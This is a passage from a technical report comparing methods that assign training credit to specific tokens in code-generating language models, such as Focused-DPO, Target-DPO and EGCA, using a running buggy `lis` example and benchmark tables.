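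Both versions of TBPO had higher average scores than DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO on both models. The gains on GSM8K are the most relevant to code, because a maths answer is also either right or wrong. However, the training pairs were general chat answers, so they do not show that the method can divide a pass/fail grade among tokens. The main experiments cover chat, summaries, reasoning and general knowledge, but include no code benchmark.

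Comparing tokens by position would also be harder with programs. If the failing version of `lis` had one extra line near the top, every later token would be compared with an unrelated one, such as a bracket with a variable name. TBPO also stops at the end of the shorter answer, so it would ignore a bug in the last lines of a longer program.

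## Can comparing a failing program with a passing one find the tokens?

Comparing a failing program with a similar passing one can narrow the search from the whole program to a few lines, but some of those lines may have nothing to do with the failure. The comparison uses both complete programs and, unlike a learned mask, needs no training. Focused-DPO gives extra weight to the part where the programs differ, while Target-DPO penalises only the lines that a repair changed. Both improved models in their original experiments, but Focused-DPO's lead over the best rival method was usually only a few problems, and most of Target-DPO's gain on its main model came from learning to imitate the passing programs.

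### How Focused-DPO builds its pairs

Zhang and colleagues extract programming concepts from open-source code and have a model write new problems around them. For each problem, the policy writes ten programs and a set of tests. They sample at a temperature of 1.5, a high setting that makes the programs more varied.

The policy may write wrong tests as well as wrong programs, so Focused-DPO ranks the two together, as CodeDPO does. It runs every program on every test and then updates their scores repeatedly. If $c$ is a program, $u$ a test and $S$ a score, the update for a program is

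$$S_{\text{new}}(c) = (1-d)\,S(c) + d\sum_{u\,:\,c\text{ passes }u} S(u),$$

where $d$ sets how quickly the scores change. The update for a test has the same form and adds up the scores of the programs that pass it.

Once the ranking is stable, the method accepts every test that the top program passes. Programs that pass all these tests count as correct and the others as incorrect, so the top program always counts as correct. If the policy often treats equal numbers as increasing, it may write `>=` in most versions of `lis`, along with a test that expects 4 for [1, 3, 3, 5]. The faulty version could then rank first, and the method would label it correct and the correct version incorrect.

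The next step matches each correct program with each incorrect one, finds their shared opening and shared ending, and treats what lies between as the middle. Among the possible pairs, it chooses the one with the highest value of

$$S(\text{correct}) - S(\text{incorrect}) + \lambda\,(\text{length of opening} + \text{length of ending}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the shared text counts. This favours programs that are far apart in the ranking but close in their text. Zhang and colleagues also drop problems that the policy solves nearly always or hardly ever, which leaves 5,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs for each model.

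In one of their examples, the task is to turn text into a valid variable name. The two programs differ only in the pattern that specifies which characters to delete, so the middle contains little besides the bug. The failing program's pattern also deletes spaces, so the next line can't split the text into words.

Most middles are much longer. In the pairs for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, the passing programs averaged 78 tokens in the opening, 57 in the middle and 34 in the ending, while the failing programs averaged 43 in the middle. The method therefore narrows the search to about a third of the program, which is still much more than a single operator.

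### Does the middle decide the result?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the opening with either the good or the bad middle and had it finish each program 20 times. The programs passed 90.0% of the time with the good middle and 3.2% with the bad one. With the bad middle, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would pass was only 11.6%.

These figures estimate the chance of passing after a given stretch of text. Calculating the advantage also requires the chance of passing after the opening alone, which the experiment did not measure. If that chance were 60%, the good middle would raise it by 30 percentage points and the bad one would lower it by 57. If it were 85%, the good middle would raise it by only 5 points and the bad one would lower it by 82.

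The researchers also selected the pairs for this contrast. Every good middle came from a program that passed and every bad one from a program that failed, and the selection favoured large differences in rank. On average, only 34 tokens of the original program follow the middle, so the model has little chance to fix a bad start or ruin a good one. If the model completed programs cut off four fifths of the way through, most would probably pass or fail as the originals did. A control with randomly chosen pairs, cut at similar points, would show how much of the gap is specific to these middles.

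Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each piece of text occurs in correct and incorrect programs. The phi coefficient in the last column measures how closely two yes-or-no properties are related, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Text | Share of correct programs with it | Share of incorrect programs with it | Phi coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | 79.1% | 73.3% | 0.07 |
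| Shared ending | 84.8% | 78.6% | 0.08 |
| Opening and good middle | 63.7% | 9.1% | 0.57 |
| Opening and bad middle | 1.2% | 55.8% | −0.61 |

The selection also helps to produce this pattern, because the opening and the ending each appear in both a correct and an incorrect program, while each middle appears in only one. Text with a low correlation can still be important, since code that every version contains, such as `def`, cannot correlate with passing.

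Before training, the model barely preferred the good middles to the bad ones. This is unsurprising, because both came from its own samples on problems it solved only some of the time. After training, it strongly preferred the good middles in the validation pairs, so some of what it learned carried over to new problems.

The places where programs go wrong also vary between models. When Zhang and colleagues compared the middles from Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeekCoder on the same problems, 32% of them overlapped, so a dataset of one model's errors would miss many of the other's.

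### Doubling the weight of the middle

Focused-DPO changes the DPO margin to

$$\Delta_{\text{F}} = \beta\Big(w\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{middle}}\rho^+_t + \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{ending}}\rho^+_t - w\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{middle}}\rho^-_t\Big),$$

with $w = 2$. The opening still cancels, as in DPO. The failing program's ending drops out, so training no longer penalises correct code that follows a bug. The passing program's ending remains, and training makes it more probable.

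Zhang and colleagues trained five models with six to seven billion parameters. Magicoder and the models marked "instruct" in the table had already been trained to follow instructions. The LiveCodeBench scores cover 880 problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | DPO | TDPO | Focused-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, instruct | HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 31.2 | 31.0 | 32.5 | 33.9 |
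| DeepSeekCoder, instruct | HumanEval+ | 70.1 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 18.1 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| Magicoder | HumanEval+ | 68.3 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | HumanEval+ | 78.7 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 24.1 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeekCoder, base | HumanEval+ | 39.6 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 42.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 15.5 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

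Focused-DPO has the highest score in every row. On HumanEval+, it leads DPO by three to seven problems. It leads TDPO, which weights all tokens equally, by one problem for three of the models, two for Magicoder and five for the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder. None of these differences means much alone, but their consistency suggests a small real benefit.

The researchers highlight a 42.86% relative improvement on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, but the starting score was very low. Qwen2.5-Coder went from 3.4% to 4.8%, or from about nine solved problems out of 270 to about thirteen.

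The method also helped a model that had already been through long preference training. It raised DeepSeekCoder-6.7B's HumanEval score from 83.5%, reached with CodeDPO, to 87.2%, which means it solved six more problems.

Further experiments on the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Coder varied the loss.

| Loss | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.1 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 85.4 | 74.3 |
| Focused-DPO, weight 1 | 87.2 | 74.9 |
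| Focused-DPO, weight 2 | 87.8 | 76.2 |
| Focused-DPO, weight 3 | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| Focused-DPO, weight 5 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Weight 2, with the failing program's ending | 86.6 | 74.9 |

With a weight of 1, the method differs from DPO only in that it leaves out the failing program's ending. This change accounts for three of the four additional problems solved on HumanEval+ and two of the seven on MBPP+. Doubling the weight adds the rest.

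A weight of 5 makes the model worse than it was before training. This may be because a failing middle averages 43 tokens, most of them probably correct, and a higher weight increases the penalty on all of them. A high weight might be safer if the middle contained only the faulty tokens.

The amount of data had an equally abrupt effect. With 2,500 pairs instead of 5,000, the model scored 84.7% on HumanEval+ and 71.9% on MBPP+, hardly better than before training. With 10,000 pairs, it scored about the same as with 5,000. This makes it harder to predict how the method would behave on another dataset.

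Ren and colleagues tested Focused-DPO on their own training problems with three instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Focused-DPO scored below DPO on HumanEval (72.6% against 74.4%) and MBPP (72.8% against 73.5%), but above it on LiveCodeBench (9.1% against 7.8%). With three billion parameters, it matched or beat DPO on all eight scores. With seven billion, it was slightly ahead on six and slightly behind on the two from BigCodeBench. In this independent test, as in the original, Focused-DPO had a modest advantage with larger models.

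### Repairing a program instead of searching for a similar one

Target-DPO creates similar programs by repairing ones that fail, whereas Focused-DPO has to find them among separate samples. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Target-DPO, which was first circulated as IterPref. The method has GPT-4o write a program and its tests, runs the program, and returns any errors to GPT-4o for another attempt, for up to five rounds.

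On the first attempt, 36.7% of the programs passed, and repair raised the share to 67.5%. Five separate samples would have produced a passing program for only 51.9% of the tasks. The resulting dataset, CodeFlow, has 59,000 pairs, each consisting of the passing version of a program and one of its earlier failing versions, picked at random.

The labels depend on the quality of GPT-4o's tests. Wu and colleagues checked the tests for 100 tasks by hand and found that all of them fitted their tasks but were fairly simple and could miss unusual inputs. Such tests might accept the faulty `lis` on the first attempt, in which case the pair would never arise.

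Target-DPO finds the changes by computing the longest common subsequence of the two programs, which is the longest series of lines that occurs in both in the same order. Any line outside this series counts as changed. If a repair alters two distant lines, this comparison marks only those two, whereas Focused-DPO's method would also include everything between them.

The loss then keeps the whole passing program but only the changed lines of the failing one. If $C$ is the set of tokens in those changed lines, the margin is

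$$\Delta_{\text{T}} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}\rho^+_t \;-\; \beta\sum_{t\,\in\,C}\rho^-_t.$$

### What the one-sided mask does to the opening

The table below compares the methods on a pair of programs that differ in one region. Each cell gives the coefficient of a token's log-ratio, as a multiple of $\beta$, first for the passing program and then for the failing one.

| Part of the program | DPO | Focused-DPO | Target-DPO | Changed text only |
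|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Changed part | +1 / −1 | +2 / −2 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| Ending | +1 / −1 | +1 / 0 | +1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Target-DPO removes the opening's log-ratios from the failing program only, so they no longer cancel as they do in DPO. The gradient of the loss shows the effect:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_{\text{T}})\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \sum_{t\,\in\,C}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x, y^-_{<t})\Big).$$

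The first term in the large brackets is the same term that supervised fine-tuning on the passing program would use. Target-DPO therefore combines supervised learning from the whole passing program with a penalty on the changed lines, and both weaken as the margin grows.

In the earlier worked example, DPO left the log-probability of `for` in the opening of `lis` unchanged, whereas Target-DPO raises it by 0.02 in the same units, in both programs. If all changes carry over between the programs, `max` in the last line also becomes more probable in both, whereas DPO made it less probable. The one-sided mask keeps the ending from becoming less probable, but it also adds a benefit that doesn't depend on finding the bug.

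### How much comes from finding the error?

The experiments by Wu and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the two effects. The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average over seven scores: HumanEval, MBPP, a stricter version of each, LiveCodeBench and two versions of BigCodeBench.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the passing programs | 63.2 |
| Target-DPO | 64.4 |
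| Target-DPO with an added supervised term | 65.3 |
| The same, also penalising one or two lines around each change | 62.9 |
| The same, with plain DPO on half of each batch | 61.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone gains 11.1 points, compared with 13.2 for the full method. Its average score on HumanEval and MBPP is 80.4, compared with 81.8 for the full method. Adding the supervised term to Target-DPO gains only 0.9 points, perhaps because the one-sided mask already supplies much of the same signal.

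Imitation helped so much because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions. This version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 61.6% on HumanEval, while Ren and colleagues report 88.4% for the instruction-trained version. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the starting model on the failing programs as if they were correct. On a slightly different measure, its average rose from about 53 to 61.0, compared with 63.0 after training on the passing programs. Much of the gain must therefore come from something the passing and failing programs share, such as GPT-4o's way of answering.

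Locating the errors mattered more for CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, which had already learned to follow instructions. Its average rose from 58.4 to 60.2 with supervised fine-tuning and to 62.5 with Target-DPO, so more than half of the gain came from the comparison with failing programs. The difference was also larger on hard tasks. On one version of BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 21.6% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 29.7% after Target-DPO, a difference of 12 problems out of 148.

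The clearest evidence for precise localisation comes from changing only how Target-DPO selects the failing program's tokens. When Wu and colleagues replaced its line comparison with a method that matches only the two programs' shared opening and ending, its average fell from 64.4 to 61.9. The loss still included the passing programs in full, so supervised learning cannot explain the difference. The drop suggests that penalising the unchanged lines between two edits hurts performance.

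Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in Focused-DPO, where a standard comparison tool did slightly worse than matching the programs' opening and ending, by three problems on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+. But Focused-DPO selects pairs whose differences are already close together, so a more detailed comparison has fewer unchanged tokens to remove between them, whereas GPT-4o's repairs may change several separate places.

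Penalising a line or two of context around each change also lowered the scores. For CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat without the supervised term, the average over six scores fell from 69.6 to 64.1, below the 65.6 it had before training. A line just before the first change cancels, so the model learns nothing from it, while a line after the change is often correct code that the loss now penalises. Penalising correct code is the more likely cause of such a large drop, because most of the passing program still contributes to supervised learning. Adding context on one side at a time would show which effect is responsible.

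Wu and colleagues tested the role of supervised learning more directly by masking both programs, so that the model trained on the changed lines alone. The model lost so much of its basic ability to write code that they could not evaluate it properly. They argue that a model needs complete correct programs to learn from. In DPO, however, the shared opening already cancels, so the symmetric mask mainly removes the code after the changed lines. The result supports the view that Target-DPO depends on the supervised learning that its one-sided mask adds. They give no scores for this experiment, so we can't tell how quickly the damage occurred or whether a lower learning rate would have prevented it.

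A loss on the changed text alone can work. Ren and colleagues got their best LiveCodeBench result with one, starting from an instruct model and using its own samples and a tenth of the learning rate used for Target-DPO. A model that already writes good programs may need less help to preserve that ability.

### A rerun with mixed results

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four models with Target-DPO to compare it with their own method, Step-KTODer, which tests a program's functions separately. Each cell shows the scores before and after Target-DPO.

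| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 60.4 → 62.8 | 55.6 → 55.8 | 5.4 → 6.8 | 5.2 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 79.9 → 80.5 | 61.9 → 63.0 | 10.1 → 10.8 | 10.0 → 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 71.3 → 73.8 | 64.0 → 62.4 | 10.8 → 10.8 | 12.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8 → 74.4 | 70.4 → 67.7 | 13.5 → 10.8 | 13.4 → 13.8 |

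The 3B model improved slightly on all four benchmarks, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse on three. The largest relative change was on LiveCodeBench, where the 1.5B model fell from 5.2% to 1.9%. If the benchmark had 268 problems, which fits the reported scores, the model solved 5 problems instead of 14. Plain DPO, trained on the models' own samples, scored 5.6% there.

The same model improved on BigCodeBench-Hard, so it had not become worse at hard problems in general. It may have learned GPT-4o's patterns from CodeFlow, and these may not suit the format of contest problems, but Nechnech and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

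The rerun's training differed greatly from the original. Wu and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of their 7B models over three passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Nechnech and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, with a learning rate of 0.0000005, a twentieth as high. They chose these settings to match their DPO runs. The rerun doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that the gains don't always carry over to other models and settings.

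Which model wrote the programs may also matter. In a separate experiment, Nechnech and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder with KTO on programs written by a Qwen model. DeepSeek-Coder scored 11.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 12.7% after training on its own programs. CodeFlow's programs also come from another model, GPT-4o, and the errors GPT-4o makes and repairs may not be the ones a smaller model needs to avoid.

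### Syntax trees, skeletons and quality scores

Ren and colleagues choose which part of the program to compare before generating any alternatives. They parse a correct solution into a syntax tree, which represents how its statements nest, and remove one complete `if`, `for`, `while` or function block. The model receives the code before and after the gap and writes five replacements. They pair each failing replacement with the passing one that differs from it by the fewest edits, and compute the loss only on the replacements.

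All other code stays the same, so the choice of block must cause the difference in the result. In `lis`, removing the `if` block would leave a gap covering the comparison and the line below it, so both repairs discussed earlier would fall inside the gap. The method still doesn't show which tokens in the block are wrong, and a block can fail merely because it doesn't fit the surrounding code. For example, a correct calculation that stores its result in `length` would fail if the last line returned `max(best)`.

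The full method, StructureCoder, trains on short blocks first and longer ones later. The 3B model scored 13.4% on LiveCodeBench with StructureCoder and 10.8% with either DPO or Focused-DPO. The 7B model scored 87.2% on HumanEval+ with StructureCoder, 84.1% with DPO and 84.8% with Focused-DPO. StructureCoder also obtains several pairs from each solution, so its advantage does not come only from localisation.

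*SkelDPO* (Yu, 2026) uses comparison to make programs faster rather than to make them pass tests. For each problem, it splits ten correct programs into the five fastest and the five slowest. It keeps the tokens that all five programs in a group share and replaces the rest with a placeholder, which produces a fast and a slow "skeleton". Training then combines a DPO loss on complete programs (weight 0.8) with one on skeletons (weight 0.2).

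SkelDPO selects tokens that similar programs share, rather than tokens that distinguish good programs from bad ones. A token such as `return` can appear in both skeletons even though it has no effect on speed. On Mercury, a benchmark of 256 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 41.4% of tasks with SkelDPO and 38.3% with CodeDPO. Its combined score for correctness and speed was 29.6 with SkelDPO and 28.2 with CodeDPO. If failing programs score zero, as the figures suggest, the average score of passing programs was slightly lower with SkelDPO, so the improvement for this model came from more correct programs rather than faster ones.

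A simpler variation is quality-aware weighting, which gives more influence to pairs whose programs differ more in quality. Focused-DPO already gives such pairs priority when building its dataset. Weighting a whole pair can reduce the effect of doubtful labels, but it scales every token's contribution by the same factor. If one program passes nine of ten tests and the other passes two, the pair may deserve more weight, but we can't tell from these scores which line made the difference.

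### When the difference is not the cause

Suppose the failing version of `lis` contains `>=` and also uses the name `length` where the passing version uses `best`. Four of the seven lines then differ, but only the comparison causes the failure. Target-DPO would penalise all four lines, and Focused-DPO's middle would cover nearly the whole function. Separately written programs often have harmless differences like these, so both methods look for or create pairs of similar programs.

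The marked line also depends on which passing program is used. If the passing program were the repair of `lis` that keeps `>=`, both methods would mark the line below the comparison instead. Neither result would show which of the policy's choices most reduced its chance of passing.

A missing line is harder still to find this way. This function should return the median of a list with an odd number of elements:

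```
def median(a):
  a = sorted(a)
  return a[len(a) // 2]
```

If the failing version lacks the second line, it contains no changed line, so Target-DPO penalises nothing and only makes the passing program more probable. For Focused-DPO, the middle of the failing program is empty. The policy's mistake was to write `return` where it should have written `a`, but both methods leave that `return` out of the failing program because it belongs to the shared ending. Plain DPO does penalise it. Removing the ending therefore avoids penalising correct code after a wrong line, but it also leaves the error unpenalised when a line is missing.

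A repair can also change more than it needs to. Wu and colleagues' prompt asked GPT-4o for richly commented code, so a new version might reword a comment while fixing the bug, and the line comparison would mark both changes. Comments don't affect Python test results, but it is harder to tell by reading the code whether other edits, such as a different loop or an extra check, were necessary.

Running the code can separate some of these cases. In the version of `lis` with both the wrong operator and the new name, one could copy each changed line on its own from the passing program into the failing one and rerun the tests. Copying the comparison would repair the function, while copying any of the other three lines would make Python stop with an error on most lists. Focused-DPO and Target-DPO do not run this check. The check takes more work when a repair needs several changes together, because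 each additional changed line doubles the number of combinations to test.

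## Can running the program show where it went wrong?

Running a program shows where it crashed, but finding the cause of a wrong answer requires something to compare the run with. Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment (EGCA) compares the run with the intermediate values of a correct program, while Step-KTODer gives each function its own tests. Control experiments suggest that both methods often locate the error, but their gains over simpler training amount to a few problems per benchmark, and both need a correct solution to start from.

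### Error messages and code that never ran

The earliest of these methods relied on error messages. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on problems from the APPS dataset. If a program stops because of an undefined name or an index out of range, RLTF adds a penalty on the line that caused the error. For a timeout or runaway recursion, the penalty covers the whole program. RLTF adds no such penalty for bad indentation, because the cause of an indentation error is hard to locate.

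The penalty on each token is larger in shorter lines, so a single line receives as much in total as a whole program would. Adding this feedback raised pass@1 on APPS from 1.37% to 1.41%, a gain of about two problems out of 5,000. It raised pass@1000 from 18.31% to 19.32%, a gain of about 50 problems.

The line in the error message is not always the one to repair. Suppose the first line of `lis` called the list `length` and the rest of the function called it `best`. On [1, 2, 3], Python would report the line that updates `best[i]`, and on [3, 2, 1] it would report the last line. Changing `length` to `best` in the first line would fix both errors.

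A program that runs to the end and returns a wrong answer produces no error message. RLTF scores such a program only as a whole, with a reward that rises with the share of tests it passes. When Liu and colleagues used RLTF to train a second model, CodeGen, fewer of its programs crashed, but more ran and gave wrong answers. They conclude that the method handles crashes better than errors of meaning.

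*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) excludes unexecuted code from the training loss. In one example, a test input ran only 75% of the program, so the result could not depend on what the other 25% would have computed. StepCoder also uses a curriculum in which the model first completes nearly finished solutions, then writes more and more of each program itself.

The researchers tested both parts on about 1,840 problems from APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS. Ordinary PPO solved 31.7% of them. Adding the mask raised this to 34.6%, adding the curriculum raised it to 35.5%, and adding both raised it to 36.1%. The mask added more than 50 solved problems to ordinary PPO, but only 11 to PPO with the curriculum. On HumanEval, the full method solved one more problem than ordinary PPO.

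StepCoder's mask doesn't help with the faulty `lis`. The list [1, 3, 3, 5] makes Python run every line of the function, so every token stays in the loss.

Software engineers have long used a finer version of the same idea. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) explains that most classical methods for locating faults rank pieces of code by which tests run them. Code is more suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests do not.

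Suppose the tests for `lis` are [1, 3, 3, 5], which fails, and [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1], which pass. All three tests run every line, except that [3, 2, 1] skips the one that updates `best[i]`. That line therefore ranks as the most suspicious, while the faulty comparison ranks no higher than the `def` line.

The values a program computes during a run contain more information than the list of lines it covered. *SemLoc* (2026) has a language model write conditions that correct code should satisfy, and turns them into checks that run with the program. On 809 real bugs, the checks distinguished between tests that coverage could not tell apart. But the method's first guess was not significantly more accurate than that of a language model given the same inputs.

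### Sorting failures before assigning blame

EGCA, which Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) present in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, also compares values, but takes the correct ones from a reference solution. It keeps GRPO's way of scoring a program against its group and changes only how that score is distributed among the program's tokens. Kumar et al. argue that this distribution matters more as models improve, because fewer programs crash and more contain a small logic error.

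Training uses one correct solution for each problem as a reference. A second language model, the debugger, reads the reference and writes structural constraints, such as which kinds of loops or data structures a program should use. EGCA adds these constraints to the prompt when the policy samples programs. It then parses each program and checks that its structure is similar enough to the reference for a meaningful comparison.

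EGCA sorts the sampled programs into four types, which determine which tokens receive the program's advantage.

| Result | Share of samples | Tokens that receive the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests and satisfies the constraints | about 45% | All |
| Violates the constraints or differs too much from the reference | about 12% | All |
| Crashes or does not compile | about 8% | Those at the reported error |
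| Runs and fails a test | about 35% | Those at the first divergence from the reference |

Programs that ran but gave a wrong answer were more than four times as common as programs that produced an error message. This explains why a method based on error locations has little effect on a model of this quality.

For a wrong answer, EGCA runs the program and the reference on the first test input that fails. It divides the run into blocks, about 12 per program on average, and records the variables after each one. If $S_k$ is the program's state after block $k$ and $S_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's state at the corresponding point, the first divergence is at

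$$k^* = \min\{k : S_k \neq S_k^{\text{ref}}\}.$$

Let $B$ be the set of tokens in that block and $A$ the program's advantage. Each token $t$ then receives

$$a_t = \begin{cases} A/|B| & \text{if } t \in B,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The shares still add up to $A$. For example, if an 80-token program has an advantage of −0.4, dividing it evenly gives each token −0.005. If the divergent block has 10 tokens, EGCA gives each of them −0.04 and the other 70 tokens zero. This removes the penalty on correct code after the bug.

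### Following `lis` step by step

This report's running example is a shortened version of Kumar and colleagues' case study. The table shows the value of `best` after each comparison on the list [1, 3, 3, 5].

| Comparison | Numbers compared | `best` with `>=` | `best` with `>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
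| 4 | 5 and 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 5 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 5 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |

The two runs first differ at the third comparison, so EGCA puts the whole penalty on the code containing `>=`. The value of `best` changes on the next line, which the reference skips at this point. To penalise the comparison, the method has to detect that the failing program should not have entered the branch.

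A mechanical comparison of values would often identify the wrong error. Suppose a program fills `best` with 0 instead of 1 and returns `max(best) + 1`. The program is correct if it uses `>`, but its values differ from the reference's from the first line. If it used `>=` by mistake, a strict comparison would flag the harmless 0 instead of the `>=`. EGCA therefore has the debugger examine both programs and their recorded values, and choose the first difference in meaning.

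The choice of reference matters too. If the reference were the repair that keeps `>=`, EGCA would not blame the comparison.

Another weakness of the formula is that a faulty program can get a positive advantage if it passes most of its tests. EGCA's reward is the share of tests passed, or zero if the program violates the constraints. Take a group with the average mix of results, and suppose that every program with a wrong answer passes 90% of the tests and every program that crashes scores zero. The group's average reward is then $0.45 + 0.35 \times 0.9 = 0.765$, so a program with a wrong answer has an advantage of +0.135.

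As printed, the formula would put this positive advantage entirely on the faulty code and make `>=` more probable. Plain GRPO would also reinforce the fault, but only along with the rest of the program. A reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise would avoid the problem, because a failing program could never score above its group's average. EGCA's overall gains suggest that such cases did not dominate training, or that the implementation handles them differently.

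### Does the location make a difference?

Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 6.7B on APPS+. The model scored 78.6% on HumanEval before training, 79.0% after GRPO and 82.1% after EGCA. The difference between GRPO and EGCA is about five problems. On MBPP, the model scored 67.4% after GRPO and 68.9% after EGCA. EGCA took 18% more time than GRPO.

In the same comparison, RLTF scored 77.9% on HumanEval and StepCoder scored 78.7%, so neither clearly improved on the starting model. The StepCoder scores match those Dou and colleagues published for their full method, so they may come from that paper rather than a new run. CodeRL+, which adds a separate training objective about how programs execute, scored highest among the other methods at 81.6%, less than one problem behind EGCA.

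Three further runs tested whether the choice of tokens matters.

| Tokens that receive the advantage | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First divergence | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| Last divergence | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| A random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| All tokens equally | 79.0 | 67.4 |

In `lis`, the last divergence is in the final line, which correctly returns the largest entry of a list that is already wrong. Training on the last divergence works less well than training on the first. Training on a random block is hardly better than treating all tokens equally, so concentrating the update on a few tokens doesn't help much by itself.

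The random control is the most useful comparison. The baselines had no constraints in their prompts, and the last row's scores are identical to those of ordinary GRPO. EGCA's lead of 3.1 percentage points over GRPO may therefore come partly from the constraints, which hint at the structure of a correct solution. If the random control kept the constraints, its gap of 2.5 points to EGCA reflects the location alone. That gap is about four problems, and each method has only one reported score.

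### How much does the debugger matter?

The debugger could also help by passing on its own knowledge of programming. To test this, the researchers trained the policy directly on code from the teacher model, and its HumanEval score fell to 60.9%. Using the teacher's judgement as a reward gave 76.3%, so neither method explains EGCA's gain.

Kumar and colleagues' other argument is weaker. EGCA scored 78.9% with a debugger of only 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 70.7% when it wrote the programs itself. They present this 8.2-point gap as evidence that the policy did not simply copy the debugger. But the policy had already scored 78.6% before training, so nearly all of the gap existed from the start.

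The same result shows how much EGCA depends on a capable debugger model to interpret the values that execution provides. With the small debugger, EGCA was no better than GRPO on HumanEval and worse on MBPP, where it scored 66.1%. The default seven-billion-parameter debugger produced the main results. Replacing it with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the HumanEval score to 83.7% but lowered the MBPP score to 67.8%.

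Relying on a reference solution also limits the method. A fast solution to `lis` keeps a sorted list and uses binary search instead of comparing every pair of numbers. If the constraints required a nested loop, this program would receive a reward of zero despite passing every test. Kumar and colleagues say that such cases appear to be rare in their data, and suggest skipping the constraint check for any program that passes. They leave longer and multi-file programs to future work.

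### Missing code

A program can also fail because the model left something out. The faulty `median` function described earlier lacked the line that sorts the list, and comparing the text of the two programs did not penalise the `return` that the model wrote too early. EGCA could penalise it. The reference sorts the list while the failing program goes straight to its last line, so the debugger could flag that line, including the `return`.

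Running a web page may not reveal which line caused a failure. If a button does nothing, the code that should respond to it may not exist, or may not appear in the record of the run. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, train models to write browser games and other interactive pages. Their method records which functions ran when an action succeeded. If the page scored above its group's average, the method strengthens the update to the tokens in those functions. If the page scored below average, those tokens receive a smaller penalty than the rest.

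The whole system raised a model's score on browser games from 68.8 to 75.3, and Wang and colleagues report that tracing made functionality improve faster. However, code that runs during a successful action may not contribute to its success.

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses failures to find a suspicious fragment, then also marks any code that encloses it, calls it or shares variables with it. This makes the method less likely to miss the cause, but it also marks more code that is correct.

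### Giving each function its own tests

Step-KTODer tests small parts of a program separately, which avoids comparing intermediate values. Nechnech and colleagues start from a correct solution, have Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct split it into functions, and keep only the versions that still pass the original tests. For `lis`, the result might look like the program below, but without the familiar fault.

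```
def can_follow(x, y):     # may y come directly after x?
  return y >= x           # fault: should be y > x

def lis(a):
  best = [1] * len(a)
  for i in range(len(a)):
    for j in range(i):
      if can_follow(a[j], a[i]):
        best[i] = max(best[i], best[j] + 1)
  return max(best)
```

The same large model then writes test inputs for each function, and running the correct reference version gives the expected outputs. The policy receives the names, arguments and descriptions of the functions and writes eight versions of their contents. Since every version has the same functions as the reference, the same tests can be run on all of them.

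The method tests each function by inserting it into the correct program and leaving the other functions unchanged. Here, `can_follow(3, 3)` should return false but returns true, so the new `can_follow` fails. The new `lis` passes because its test uses the correct `can_follow`. An error in one function therefore cannot affect another's label.

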